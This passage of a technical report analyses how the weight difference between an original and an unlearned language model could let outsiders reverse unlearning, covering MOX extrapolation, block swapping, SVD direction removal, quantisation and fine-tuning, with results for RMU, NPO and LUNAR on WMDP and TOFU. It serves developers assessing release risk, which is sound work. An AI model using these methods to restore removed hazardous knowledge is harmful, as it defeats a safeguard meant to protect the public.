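A retain term may also make δ more specific. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss in NPO from 0 to 2, both forget quality and utility on TOFU improved. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the wording in which the model answers, while the NPO term removes the particular facts. If they are right, adding the retain term leaves a δ with more of those facts and less of everything else, which would help an outsider trying to recover them.

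### Negation and model extrapolation

For negated task vectors, no approximation is necessary. Huang and colleagues call their version model extrapolation, or MOX. They train the memorisation model with a KL penalty, which keeps its predictions on the retain set close to the original's, and then compute

θ_u = (1 + α)θ_o − αθ_mem,

where θ_mem is the memorisation model and α is a positive number. Subtracting θ_o from both sides gives δ = α(θ_o − θ_mem), and therefore

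θ_mem = θ_o − δ/α.

Anyone who has the original and unlearned models and knows α can recover the memorisation model exactly, apart from rounding. This follows from the definition of the method, so it needs no experiment. If a weight was 0.80 in the original and 0.74 after unlearning with α = 4, it was 0.815 in the memorisation model. Rounding errors in the published unlearned model matter less when α is large, because the formula divides them by α.

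If the outsider doesn't know α, it is the one number they have to find. Huang and colleagues needed 4.7 seconds to compute the extrapolation for five values of α on a 7-billion-parameter model, so trying many values takes almost no time. The outsider needs a way to test for forget-set knowledge, such as a few known questions, to recognise the best value.

If a developer's original model is already public, releasing a model unlearned with MOX or ordinary negation also lets others recover a model that the developer trained specifically to reproduce the forget set. How much more of the forget set that model can reproduce than the original depends on the data. On TOFU, the original already repeats the forget-set answers almost word for word, so memorisation can add little. It could add more for personal details that appeared only once or twice in a huge training corpus, since the original may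 have learned them only partially.

The table shows MOX's results on TOFU with Llama-2-7B. Overlap is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest word sequence that the model's answer shares with the true one. The last column, computed from λ = −1/α, gives the memorisation model's position on each line.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap, forget set | Overlap, retain set | Multiplier that gives θ_mem |
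|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0000 | 0.6346 | 0.9851 | 0.9833 | – |
| Retrained | 1.0000 | 0.6267 | 0.4080 | 0.9833 | – |
| MOX, α = 0.5 | 0.0146 | 0.6305 | 0.4812 | 0.9810 | −2 |
| MOX, α = 1 | 0.0182 | 0.6358 | 0.4732 | 0.9788 | −1 |
| MOX, α = 2 | 0.0256 | 0.6410 | 0.4555 | 0.9701 | −0.5 |
| MOX, α = 4 | 0.0625 | 0.6504 | 0.4697 | 0.9653 | −0.25 |
| MOX, α = 8 | 0.0319 | 0.6420 | 0.4658 | 0.9016 | −0.125 |

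Zhang and colleagues count a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, and only α = 4 of these five settings meets that threshold. In the same comparison, plain negation scored 0.0069 and NPO scored 0.0068. The NPO score is lower than in Zhang and colleagues' own results, partly because Huang and colleagues score each method after its last training pass, whereas Zhang and colleagues plotted each at its best. Overlap with the forget-set answers is already close to the retrained model's 0.408 at α = 0.5 and changes little up to α = 8. A model can reach 0.408 by getting the form of the answer right and the facts wrong.

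On MUSE's news articles, the scores keep falling as α rises. δ is proportional to α, so removing half of it from the α = 4 model gives the α = 2 model, provided that both use the same memorisation model. The scores at lower α therefore show what removing part of δ would recover. VerbMem is 1.2 at α = 4, 18.2 at α = 2, 27.7 at α = 1 and 36.5 at α = 0.5, compared with 58.4 for the original model and 20.8 for a retrained one. An outsider who removed half of δ would only reach about the level of a model that never saw the articles. Removing the last eighth would bring back 22 points, more than removing any earlier eighth.

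MOX also resisted relearning somewhat better than the other methods. The original model scores 5.21 on a WMDP-derived measure. Fine-tuning raised the MOX model's score from 0.54 to 3.82 and the NPO model's from 0.98 to 5.01, so relearning recovered about 70% of the lost score for MOX and 95% for NPO. With MOX, an outsider can therefore recover more with δ than by relearning, and can also use δ to go past the original model and reach the memorisation model.

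Huang and colleagues prove that their training converges without collapsing into gibberish, under assumptions about the smoothness and shape of the loss. Their guarantee applies to the memorisation model, which is the one that reversal returns. The unlearned model is an extrapolation that no training run produced. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) likewise reports a proof that the task-vector method converges, and finds that negation degrades a model cumulatively when deletion requests keep arriving. Publishing each new version also creates a risk, since the difference between two consecutive versions isolates the memorisation of one request.

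### Variants that prevent exact recovery

MOX has a momentum variant, which had the best forget quality on TOFU (0.0680) and averages unlearned models during training. At each update, the new average is 0.675 times the current unlearned model plus 0.325 times the previous average. Every model in the average has the form (1 + α)θ_o − αθ_mem for a different checkpoint of θ_mem, and the averaging weights sum to one. An outsider who computes θ_o − δ/α therefore gets a running average of memorisation checkpoints instead of the final memorisation model, with 67.5% of the weight on the latest checkpoint, 21.9% on the one before and 7.1% on the one before that. An average of checkpoints from one training run is usually a working model too, so the momentum variant probably offers little protection.

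Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, make exact recovery harder in two ways. They compute the task vector from an earlier base model θ_0 that saw neither the forget set nor the retain set, and they multiply each entry by its own number between 0 and 1:

θ_u = θ_o − W ⊙ (θ_fgt − θ_0),

where θ_fgt is the base model after training on the forget set alone, W is the list of multipliers and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. To get θ_fgt back, an outsider needs θ_0 as well as both models, and has to divide by W. In one version, W is the size of the forget-set gradient divided by the sum of the forget-set and retain-set gradients' sizes, so computing it requires the forget set.

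None of this changes the sign of any entry, so −δ still moves every weight in the direction that training on the forget set moved it. It keeps the largest share of the original change where the forget set matters more. Cai and colleagues introduced W because plain negation caused collateral damage. When they unlearned 1% of TOFU's authors, most of the 30 largest entries pointed in the direction that raises the loss on the retain set. Reversing a plain negation would, to first order, lower that loss again through those entries, and an evaluator could mistake this repair for recovered knowledge. W should reduce both the damage and the risk of that mistake.

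Kim and colleagues fine-tune 10 to 30 models on the forget set with different settings and average their task vectors, keeping only the 5 to 10% of entries whose sign is the same in all of them. Reversing the result gives a model that no training run produced, in which at least 90% of the weights have their original values. This model might still contain a fairly concentrated version of the forget set, since the remaining entries are those that changed in the same direction in every training run, but algebra alone can't show whether it does.

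The effects of reversing two other methods are also predictable but less interesting. When a developer sets selected weights to zero, as in Chen and colleagues' method, λ = −1 doubles those weights, which isn't the same as training them. When a developer retrains from new random weights, there is no reason to expect that moving past the original weights would produce anything useful.

### Redirection

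LUNAR is the easiest redirection method to analyse because it can work by training a single weight matrix. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, choose one layer's down-projection, the final matrix multiplication in its feed-forward block, and freeze everything else. Let h be the row of numbers that enters this matrix, W the original matrix and ΔW its change. At multiplier λ the output is

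h(W + λΔW) = hW + λhΔW.

Nothing before this matrix has changed, so h is the same for every λ and the shift in the output is exactly proportional to λ. Training pushes the shift towards zero on retain-set text and towards a fixed vector v on forget-set text. The vector v points towards the activations for reference prompts that the model already declines to answer, such as questions about imaginary countries.

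At λ = 0 the shift disappears and the original answer returns. At λ = −1 the shift is −v, which moves the activation as far away from the reference prompts as unlearning moved it towards them. That might make the model more likely to answer, including incorrectly, but it can't supply a fact, because v is the same for every question in the forget set and so can't contain their different answers.

Shen and colleagues also derive the ideal matrix by least squares. Leaving out a small regularisation term, their formula reduces to

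ΔW = u vᵀ,

where u is a column of numbers chosen so that hu is as close as possible to 1 for forget-set text and 0 for retain-set text. The ideal change therefore consists of a rule for recognising forget-set inputs and one direction in which to push them. In practice, they train the matrix by gradient descent, and the result only approximates this form.

With RMU, the shift is not exactly proportional to λ, because RMU changes three layers with non-linear steps between them. Its usual target is a random vector. *Beyond Forgetting* proves that a random vector is nearly at right angles to any given direction that represents a concept. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Zephyr-7B, the formula gives a probability above 99.8% that the cosine between the two is at most 0.06. The reverse of a random vector is also a random direction, so neither direction is likely to help the model answer.

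The same paper provides evidence that movement in either direction can remove knowledge. Its researchers first found a direction in Zephyr-7B's activations that separates true answers from false ones. They then trained one model to add that direction to its activations on hazardous text, and another to remove the component along it. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 54.4% to 28.2% with addition and to 32.9% with removal. But the score on a multiple-choice truthfulness test rose from 39.0% to 44.9% with addition and fell to 26.1% with removal. Reversing a redirection might well flip a side effect such as truthfulness, then, while leaving the removed knowledge just as inaccessible. However, these were two separate training runs, and removing a component is not quite the same as extrapolating past the original model.

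### A toy comparison

A model with a single fact illustrates the contrast. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the fact's score. The score is 2 in the original model and 5 in the memorisation model. Negation with α = 1 lowers the original's score by the same difference of 3, to −1. If the score changes in proportion to the weights, s = 2 − 3λ everywhere on the line.

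For redirection, suppose the fact stays in the model at s = 2 and unlearning adds a disturbance n = 4λ. The disturbance obstructs the answer whether n is positive or negative, so the score is 2 − |n|.

| Multiplier λ | Negation: score | Negation: probability | Redirection: score | Redirection: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unlearned) | −1 | 0.27 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.50 |
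| 0 (original) | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.88 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 5 | 0.99 | −2 | 0.12 |

With negation, λ = −1 gives the memorisation model, with its probability of 0.99 for the answer, but with redirection it gives a model as unlikely to give the answer as the unlearned one. Someone who tested only the multipliers from 1 to 0 would see the answer return in both cases and might conclude that the two weight differences are equally dangerous.

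A developer can check which case is closer without a full experiment by evaluating the model on the forget set at λ = 0.1 and λ = −0.1, which takes two additions and no training. If one score rises and the other falls, δ has a first-order effect on the knowledge, and extrapolation is worth testing properly. If both fall, the original is at a peak, as in the redirection column. The product g·δ gives the same information from a single gradient computation. Real cases will be mixed, since a disturbance can happen to favour some answers over others.

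### The linearity that negation needs

The negation column assumes that the score changes in proportion to the weights, which is the first-order approximation applied to the model's output:

f(x; θ_o + d) ≈ f(x; θ_o) + dᵀ∇f(x; θ_o).

Huang and colleagues rely on this approximation to justify MOX. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested it on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They fine-tuned CLIP on eight image-classification tasks, then applied the task vectors both to the real network and to a linearised copy in which the approximation holds exactly. For the smallest model, adding all eight vectors raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4% in the real network but only to 57.1% in the copy. Fine-tuning evidently relied on non-linear effects that the copy lacks.

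Negation gave the opposite result. Subtracting one task's vector, while keeping 95% of the accuracy on a control task, reduced accuracy on the target task to 24.0% in the real network and 14.8% in the linearised copy. Fine-tuning in a linearised model as well reduced it further, to 10.9%. Negation therefore doesn't require linearity, but it is more effective with it.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task arithmetic requires weight disentanglement, meaning that moving along one task's vector changes the model's output only on that task's inputs. In their measurements, disentanglement held well near the original weights but broke down when the multipliers exceeded 1. They found it only in pretrained models, not in randomly initialised ones. Disentanglement places no condition on how the output changes on the task's own inputs, so it can't by itself guarantee that reversing a harmful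 change will help. In effect, we can use disentanglement to predict how much a reversal will harm the rest of the model, but we need linearity to predict whether the forget-set knowledge will grow.

An outsider who reverses MOX relies less on the approximation than the developer who applied it. With α = 4, the unlearned model is four times as far from the original as the memorisation model is, and the developer has to trust the approximation over that whole distance. The outsider moves only a quarter as far from the original to reach the memorisation model, which was produced by ordinary gradient descent.

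### When negation spreads to related content

*When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the linear approximation by studying a much smaller model, a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task in its theory is a yes-or-no classification that depends on one pattern in the input. The correlation ρ between two tasks is positive if learning one helps with the other (aligned tasks), negative if it hurts (contradictory tasks) and zero if the tasks are irrelevant to each other.

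They start from a model with the first task's vector, add k times the second task's vector, and ask when the resulting model keeps the first task and loses the second. For irrelevant tasks, any k of zero or below works, as long as its magnitude isn't too large. For contradictory tasks, a range of negative values works. For aligned tasks, the theorem guarantees success only if the alignment is not too strong and k is small and non-negative. Subtracting the second task's vector from a model that has learned an aligned task also removes part of that task.

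An experiment on coloured digits follows the same pattern. Both tasks were to tell odd digits from even ones, but the colours correlated with the answer differently in each task. The researchers chose the k that gave the largest accuracy gap between the two tasks.

| Relation between tasks | Best k | Accuracy on the task to keep | Accuracy on the task to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
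| Aligned | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

For irrelevant tasks, accuracy on the task to forget fell to the level of guessing. For contradictory tasks, it fell to 5.0%. A score this far below chance means that the information is still there in inverted form, not that forgetting was more complete, because swapping the two answers would give 95% accuracy.

For their language model test, they fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice* together to produce the original model. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Phi-1.5 on the first Harry Potter book alone and computed its task vector. Subtracting the whole vector from the original model lowered ROUGE-L overlap with the first book by 37.2%. Overlap with the second book fell by 34.7%, although the vector came only from the first, and overlap with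 *Pride and Prejudice* fell by 15.1%. On a measure that compares the outputs of the fine-tuned models, the first Harry Potter book had a correlation of 0.498 with the second and 0.239 with *Pride and Prejudice*.

The fall for *Pride and Prejudice* roughly indicates general damage, and the extra 20 points for the second Harry Potter book are probably due to shared characters, setting and style. The theory also covers adding task vectors. When two tasks are aligned, a model that already has one task's vector can do both tasks well after a fairly small amount of the other's is added, and this amount decreases with closer alignment. Reversing a negation is such an addition, so an outsider who reverses the unlearning of one book should expect to regain some knowledge of its sequel too, even past the original model's level. However, Li, Zhang and colleagues did not try values of k above 0 on the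 books.

A compressed copy of δ may be enough to reverse the unlearning. In the one-layer model, the guarantees hold almost unchanged when rank-one matrices replace each task vector's weight matrices, because each task depends on a single pattern. With a rank-32 adapter, which trains 0.35% of the parameters, the three books' scores fell by 35.5%, 24.1% and 13.8%. *Model Merging* (2026) finds that task vectors are naturally low-rank within each layer, so a developer shouldn't assume that a small or lossy file is harmless.

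## Subtracting the difference, whole or in part

Subtracting all of δ from an unlearned model restores the original weights, usually exactly. When a weight's original and unlearned values are within a factor of two of each other, their difference can be stored exactly in the same number format, so θ_u − δ equals the stored original weight. Experiments can still show how small a part of δ is enough to recover the removed knowledge.

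The answer matters to a developer because outsiders may get hold of δ for a single layer, a compressed copy of it, or a rough estimate. If a small part restores most of the knowledge, a partial leak is about as bad as a full one. The recovered share puts different experiments on one scale:

R = (a − a_u) / (a_o − a_u),

where a is the accuracy after the partial subtraction, a_u the unlearned model's accuracy and a_o the original's. R is 0 if nothing came back and 1 if everything did. Unlike a plain ratio of accuracies, it gives no credit for guessing.

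### Sweeping the multiplier

The simplest procedure is to compute θ(λ) as λ goes from 1 to 0 in steps of, for example, 0.1, and to test each model on the forget set, the retain set and harmless material from the same field. The evaluator looks for the largest λ at which R passes some level, such as one half, and checks whether scores on the harmless material rise at the same time, which would suggest repair.

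Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, ran the closest experiment to this sweep on language models. They blended the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions, which gives the same line of models as θ(λ), and scored the blends on MUSE. The unlearning methods they tested included gradient ascent, NPO and RMU.

For much of the line, the blend behaved like the original, and strong forgetting began only after the weights had moved past a threshold. Verbatim recall of the removed text fell first, followed by the ability to answer questions about it. An outsider subtracting δ moves the weights in the opposite direction, so they would regain the facts first and the exact wording last. They would need to subtract only enough of δ to get back below the threshold. If the threshold lay at λ = 0.7, for example, subtracting 30%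 of δ would be enough.

The late return of exact wording is consistent with the MOX scores on news articles, where the last eighth of δ restored more verbatim recall than any earlier eighth. For a publisher worried about copyright, a partial leak may therefore be less harmful than a full one. For hazardous knowledge, this order is unfavorable because the facts, which the developer wanted to remove, return before the exact wording.

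Part of the threshold may come from how researchers measure forgetting. On TOFU, overlap with the removed answers changed earlier and more smoothly than forget quality did. Forget quality is a p-value, so it stays near zero for most of the way and would jump late even if the knowledge faded evenly. The question-answering score on MUSE is better evidence because it has no built-in delay.

A sweep for private data should also include a membership test at every point, because two models with nearly the same recall scores can differ widely in how easily an outsider could tell whose data the developer deleted. Cheng and Amiri connected two RMU models, unlearned from the same original with different random seeds, by a smooth curve through weight space. Recall of the news articles and of the retain set hardly changed along the curve, but PrivLeak swung between −100 and +100. The curve does not run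 back to the original model, so this is only indirect evidence about subtraction.

Results from image classifiers seem at first to contradict the idea of a gradual return. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, interpolated between original and unlearned networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The unlearned networks were meant to forget a random tenth of the training images. None of the intermediate models was useful, and the unlearned endpoint was always the best model on each line. The researchers attribute this to barriers, regions of high loss that a straight line can't avoid.

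At least part of the result has a simpler explanation, which is that the three unlearned endpoints had forgotten too little to begin with. Shi and Wang call a model good if it behaves like a retrained one. The retrained network misclassified 10.5% of the forget set, while the endpoints misclassified 0.4%, 4.1% and 0.06%, so moving back towards the original could only widen the gap. Shi and Wang count that change as failure, but an outsider trying to recover the removed knowledge wants it, so the experiment gives little reason to think that partial subtraction fails.

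The same researchers did find better models between the two endpoints when they replaced the line with a curve. The curve bends towards a third set of weights, which they trained on forget-set and retain-set data, and its best models lay in the quarter nearest the unlearned end. Someone who has only δ can't follow that curve, because δ defines only a straight line.

### Restoring one block at a time

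An outsider can also subtract δ completely in some layers and leave it in the others, instead of shrinking every entry. Language models such as Zephyr-7B are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which many researchers regard as the main store of facts.

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made an early attempt. They treated the feed-forward part as a memory whose output is

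M = m W_V,

where each row of the value matrix W_V holds some stored content and the coefficients m set how strongly each row contributes. They made Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B forget ten well-known concepts each, using two fine-tuning methods. Then they restored one component at a time, in windows of five neighbouring blocks, and measured how much closer the next-token scores came to the original model's. A score of 1 meant a perfect match and 0 meant no improvement.

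Restoring the value matrices recovered almost none of the knowledge, with scores below 0.001 in every window. Restoring the attention outputs raised the score above 0.3 from the middle blocks onward and above 0.4 in the late blocks. Restoring the coefficients of just the last two or three blocks raised it to 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention outputs together raised it above 0.9. Hong and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had left the stored knowledge in place and changed how the model retrieves it.

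The near-zero scores alone would not support that conclusion, because a memory can't be used while its retrieval is blocked, whether or not the memory itself is damaged. The better evidence is that the unlearned value matrices produced nearly the original output when given the original coefficients. But only the value-matrix test subtracts part of δ. In the other tests, the researchers copied activations from the original model as it processed the same question, and those activations may have contained part of the answer.

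Sharma and Trivedi (*Representational Inertia*, 2026) swapped whole blocks, which is a true partial subtraction, in three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B. RMU had changed only blocks 6 to 8. ELM, another method that edits a few layers, had changed blocks 5 to 8, and SimNPO, a variant of NPO, had changed the whole network. The original model scored 65.0% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracies.

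| Unlearned model | Accuracy before | Original blocks put back | Accuracy after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 30.3% | 6 | 63% | 94% |
| RMU | 30.3% | 7 | 62% | 91% |
| RMU | 30.3% | 8 | 47% | 48% |
| ELM | 24.2% | 6 and 7 | 60% | 88% |
| ELM | 24.2% | 7 and 8 | 64% | 98% |
| SimNPO | 46.0% | best single block | 55% | 47% |
| SimNPO | 46.0% | best run of four | 62% | 84% |
| SimNPO | 46.0% | runs of eight, starting at blocks 6 to 11 | 62–64% | 84–95% |

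For RMU, subtracting one block's worth of δ recovers nearly as much knowledge as subtracting all of it. The reverse experiment helps explain why. When the researchers put a single unlearned RMU block into the original model, accuracy stayed between 64 and 66%, and it fell to 30% only when they put in all three. The three changes suppress the knowledge only in combination, so removing either of the first two undoes most of the effect. A developer who splits an RMU patch into one file per layer therefore gains hardly any protection if one of the files leaks.

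SimNPO spread its change over roughly eight to ten blocks, so an outsider needs a larger part of δ to reverse it. Swapping up to eight consecutive unlearned blocks into the original model never brought its accuracy below 57%. SimNPO also removed much less knowledge, leaving accuracy at 46%. Its resistance to single-block swaps therefore doesn't show that it unlearns better overall.

### Does the answer come from the unlearned model?

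Sharma and Trivedi obtained most of their results by a related procedure they call stitching. They run the original model on a question, copy its activations after some block at every position in the text, and let the unlearned model finish from there. Because the copy overwrites everything the later blocks would otherwise receive, stitching after block 6 is the same as replacing the first six blocks with the original's. This raised the RMU model to 63.2%, even though two of the three blocks that unlearning had changed still ran afterwards.

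This could mean that the unlearned model still has the knowledge, or that the original model computed the answer and passed it on. As a control, the researchers gave the original model the same question with its four options reordered, so that a different letter was correct. If the stitched model relied on its own processing of the unshuffled question, it should choose the letter that was correct in that version.

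| Model and stitching point | Correct for the shuffled question | Correct for the unshuffled question |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after block 6 | 60.6% | 12.6% |
| RMU, after block 7 | 63.8% | 11.8% |
| ELM, after block 7 | 62.5% | 12.0% |
| SimNPO, after block 14 | 64.0% | 11.0% |

The stitched models answered the shuffled question. Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the original model's activations carry the answer into the stitched models, and that recovery under full stitching does not prove that the unlearned model retained anything.

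The second half of that is right, but the control doesn't show where the answer comes from. Nothing from the unshuffled question reaches the later blocks, so the stitched model couldn't answer it. The copied activations must contain the question and its options, and may also contain a finished answer. In a more informative test from the same experiment, the researchers copied activations for only the last position in the text, or the last five, and the RMU model stayed at about 30%. Evidently the answer was not yet present at the end of the prompt after block 6, and the later blocks still had to compute it from the earlier positions.

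The dispute matters little for deciding whether to publish δ, since anyone who puts the original blocks back gets a model that answers. It matters more for judging the unlearned model on its own, which requires tests that don't use the original. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the correct letter from each model's own activations, where guessing would give 25%. The classifiers reached 67% for the original model, 33% for RMU, 32% for ELM and 53% for SimNPO. Classifiers that judged each option separately did better on the unlearned models, with 48% for RMU, 51% for ELM and 59% for SimNPO, against 63% for the original. Some knowledge therefore survived in all three unlearned models, though RMU and ELM clearly held less than the original, or at least held it in a less readable form.

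### Removing the strongest directions

A third way to divide δ cuts across layers and multipliers. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the change in a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …,

in order of decreasing strength σ. Each piece works like a small rule. It measures how far the input points along the direction v, multiplies the result by σ, and adds that amount of the direction u to the output. All the u directions are at right angles to one another, and so are all the v directions. The squared size of ΔW is the sum of the squared strengths, so if these are 10, 2 and 1, the first piece accounts for 100/105, or 95%, of it.

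Subtracting the k strongest pieces from the unlearned matrix W_u leaves

W_o + (the pieces from k + 1 onward),

where W_o is the original matrix. If a few pieces make up most of δ, this is close to the original. If δ is spread over thousands of pieces of similar strength, removing a few achieves little.

LUNAR is the extreme case, because its ideal change is a single piece of this kind. An independent test confirmed this on Llama-2-7B, where LUNAR had changed one matrix in layer 22 to unlearn data from PISTOL, a synthetic dataset of legal contracts. SVD showed that a single piece made up almost all of the change (it was nearly rank one). The unlearned model gave the right answer about 5% of the time. Removing the part of the matrix's output along the top direction raised that to 100%.

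The matrix has about 45 million entries, but the direction is a list of only 4,096 numbers, which takes up 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Someone could therefore completely undo this kind of unlearning with a leaked file far too small to contain a model, or even an ordinary adapter.

In the same test, the true direction restored 100% of the answers, but an outsider without δ recovered far fewer. Estimating the direction from the unlearned model's activations alone restored only 45%, even though the estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.988 with the true direction. Relearning by reinforcement, which rewarded the model for answers that overlapped with the true text, reached 60%. The test used synthetic contracts, and LUNAR changed only one layer. A version spread over several layers might be harder to reverse.

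Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, developed a more general method, WeightWatch, for someone who has both models but none of the fine-tuning data. In every block they take the two matrices that write directly to the model's running activations, one in the attention part and one in the feed-forward part. They apply SVD to the change in each and keep the 20 strongest output directions. Next they run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations, with the unlearned topic filtered out, and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. When a later input falls outside the recorded range for some direction u, they remove that direction from the activation a:

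a_new = a − (a·u)u, with u of length 1.

WeightWatch changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. It is more selective than subtracting the weight difference because it acts only on unusual inputs. But it is also cruder, because it removes everything in the activations along u, including whatever the original model had there.

On Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU, the outcome depended on how readily the method stepped in. All scores are accuracies in per cent.

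| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| Unlearned | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| WeightWatch, stepping in on 0.94% of ordinary inputs | 39.7 | 31.4 | 56.5 |
| WeightWatch, stepping in on 8.54% of ordinary inputs | 56.2 | 34.3 | 57.0 |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the last row as a recovery of 76.92% of the original biology performance and 38.61% of the cybersecurity performance. These percentages are recovered shares, as defined by R, while the biology score itself reached 88% of its original value. The general knowledge score hardly changed, but they reported only the overall figure, which could hide a rise in harmless biology or computer security. Some of the gain could therefore come from repairing harmless knowledge in those fields.

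Other experiments on the same RMU model show that knowing δ helps reverse the suppression, but that an outsider could reverse much of it without δ. Using only the unlearned model, Sharma and Trivedi took the average activation on hazardous biology questions, subtracted the average on general questions, and removed the resulting direction after block 7. Accuracy on 891 held-out questions rose from 31.0% to 48.9%, recovering roughly half of the lost accuracy. When they instead used the average difference between the original model's activations and the unlearned model's, accuracy reached 55.2%, recovering about 70% of the loss. Using a random direction of the same size left accuracy at 31.2%.

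Removing the strongest directions of δ, as WeightWatch does, failed to restore the correct answers in a model that had learned false facts in place of the removed ones. Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned this model, Llama-2-7B-chat, on obfuscated facts about Harry Potter. WeightWatch could still use those directions to detect the topic, and flagged 86% of questions about the books, compared with 34% of the hazardous questions for RMU. In one example, the treated model again placed a character in the Harry Potter series, but then named the wrong author and invented a planet for the character to live on.

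Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this kind of training changes the model's knowledge more deeply. Alternatively, the false facts may be spread over more directions than the method removes, or deleting a direction may remove its influence without restoring the correct fact. The paper gives no recovery score for this example, so it is hard to say how complete the resistance is. The result applies only to removing a few directions from activations, not to subtracting all of δ.

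A developer could obstruct these methods by reordering the published model's internal units, since δ is meaningful only if the two models' weights are in corresponding positions. Zhong and Raghunathan mention this shuffling as a way to evade WeightWatch, but say an unexpectedly large weight difference would reveal it. An outsider with the original model could then try to match the units again.

### Rounding the weights

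People who run open models on their own computers often quantise them, which means rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values (16 with 4 bits) to save memory. This rounding can cancel part of δ even if nobody has the original model or intends to reverse the unlearning.

The weight in the earlier example was 0.80 before unlearning and 0.74 after it. If the 16 allowed values run from −1.6 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2, both numbers round to 0.8 and the change disappears. With 8 bits there are 256 values over the same range, about 0.012 apart, so the two weights round to values five steps apart. Coarse rounding is therefore most likely to undo unlearning that makes very small changes, for example to protect the retain set.

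Even so, rounding can leave the average of δ unchanged. Suppose the original weights lie at random positions between allowed values spaced s apart, and unlearning changed a weight by d, which is smaller than s. The rounded weight changes with probability |d|/s, and when it does, it moves by the full s. In the example, 30% of such weights would move by 0.2 each, so the average change would still be 0.06. The rounded models differ in far fewer weights than the unrounded ones, but by much more in each. Whether the knowledge returns depends on how the network responds to this sparse, noisy copy of δ, which arithmetic can't predict.

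Researchers have found that quantising an unlearned model can restore the removed knowledge. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) as part of the evidence that unlearning methods are vulnerable. Shen and colleagues, however, report that LUNAR withstands quantisation. LUNAR changes a single matrix, and that change may be large enough to survive rounding. Testing for this takes little effort. Before publishing, a developer can quantise both the original and the unlearned model to 4 and 8 bits in the formats that users favour, and score all the versions on the forget set.

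### Fine-tuning that moves back along δ

Ordinary fine-tuning may also subtract part of δ. Kodama and colleagues studied this in networks small enough to inspect weight by weight. Each had two layers and learned to recognise whether an input satisfied at least one clause, such as "these four variables are all true", of a logical formula. One clause stood for the knowledge to remove, which the researchers did by gradient ascent, by negating a task vector, or by distillation, in which a new network learns from the old one using only the permitted data.

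They then fine-tuned the unlearned networks on the other clauses alone. After negation, 83% of the networks recognised the removed clause again within 60 passes over the data, typically after 14. After gradient ascent, 46% did, typically after 37. None of the distilled students recovered it.

To see how the clause came back, the researchers compared the weight change from unlearning with the change from later fine-tuning, for each neuron and clause. They measured what fraction of the second change was parallel to the first. For negation, the averages ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, and the results for gradient ascent were similar. Random drift would not have produced such figures. Kodama and colleagues infer that fine-tuning on unrelated material pulls the weights back towards their original values, because the removed clauses share features that the network needs for the remaining ones.

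The set-up probably inflates these numbers. Each comparison involves only as many weights as the clause has variables, often about four, and even two random directions in four dimensions have an average parallel fraction of 0.42. A neuron that detects a clause also has similar weights for all the clause's variables, so almost any change that strengthens or weakens the clause moves those weights together. Language models have neither property, and the nearest evidence from them is Xiao and colleagues' finding that relearning often undoes more than 90% of the change along the main activation directions.

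A developer could check this directly by fine-tuning the unlearned model on harmless text and calculating how far the weights move back along δ:

c = −(θ_ft − θ_u)·δ / (δ·δ),

where θ_ft is the fine-tuned model. A value of 0.3 would mean that fine-tuning had subtracted the equivalent of 30% of δ, although the model would also have moved in other directions. If a sweep has already shown that the knowledge returns at λ = 0.7, a customer's routine fine-tuning could restore it by accident.

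The distilled students in the toy experiment behaved differently because they had learned a new internal arrangement. Their weights for the removed clause were almost at right angles to the original network's, whereas gradient ascent and negation had barely changed the direction of those weights. Fine-tuning on all the clauses, including the removed one, did not restore it within 60 passes. Only training on the removed clause alone restored it, after 17 passes.

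## Scaling the difference past the original model

Extrapolation is the only use of δ that could make a release more dangerous than publishing the original model, because the outsider hopes to get a model that knows more of the forget set than the original did. If the developer unlearned by negation, it follows from algebra that one multiplier below 0 gives the memorisation model that Huang and colleagues train. For gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, only an experiment can show whether extrapolation produces such a model, and nobody appears to have published one on a language model. Cheng and Amiri came closest, but the 16 evenly spaced points they scored all lie between the original and unlearned weights.

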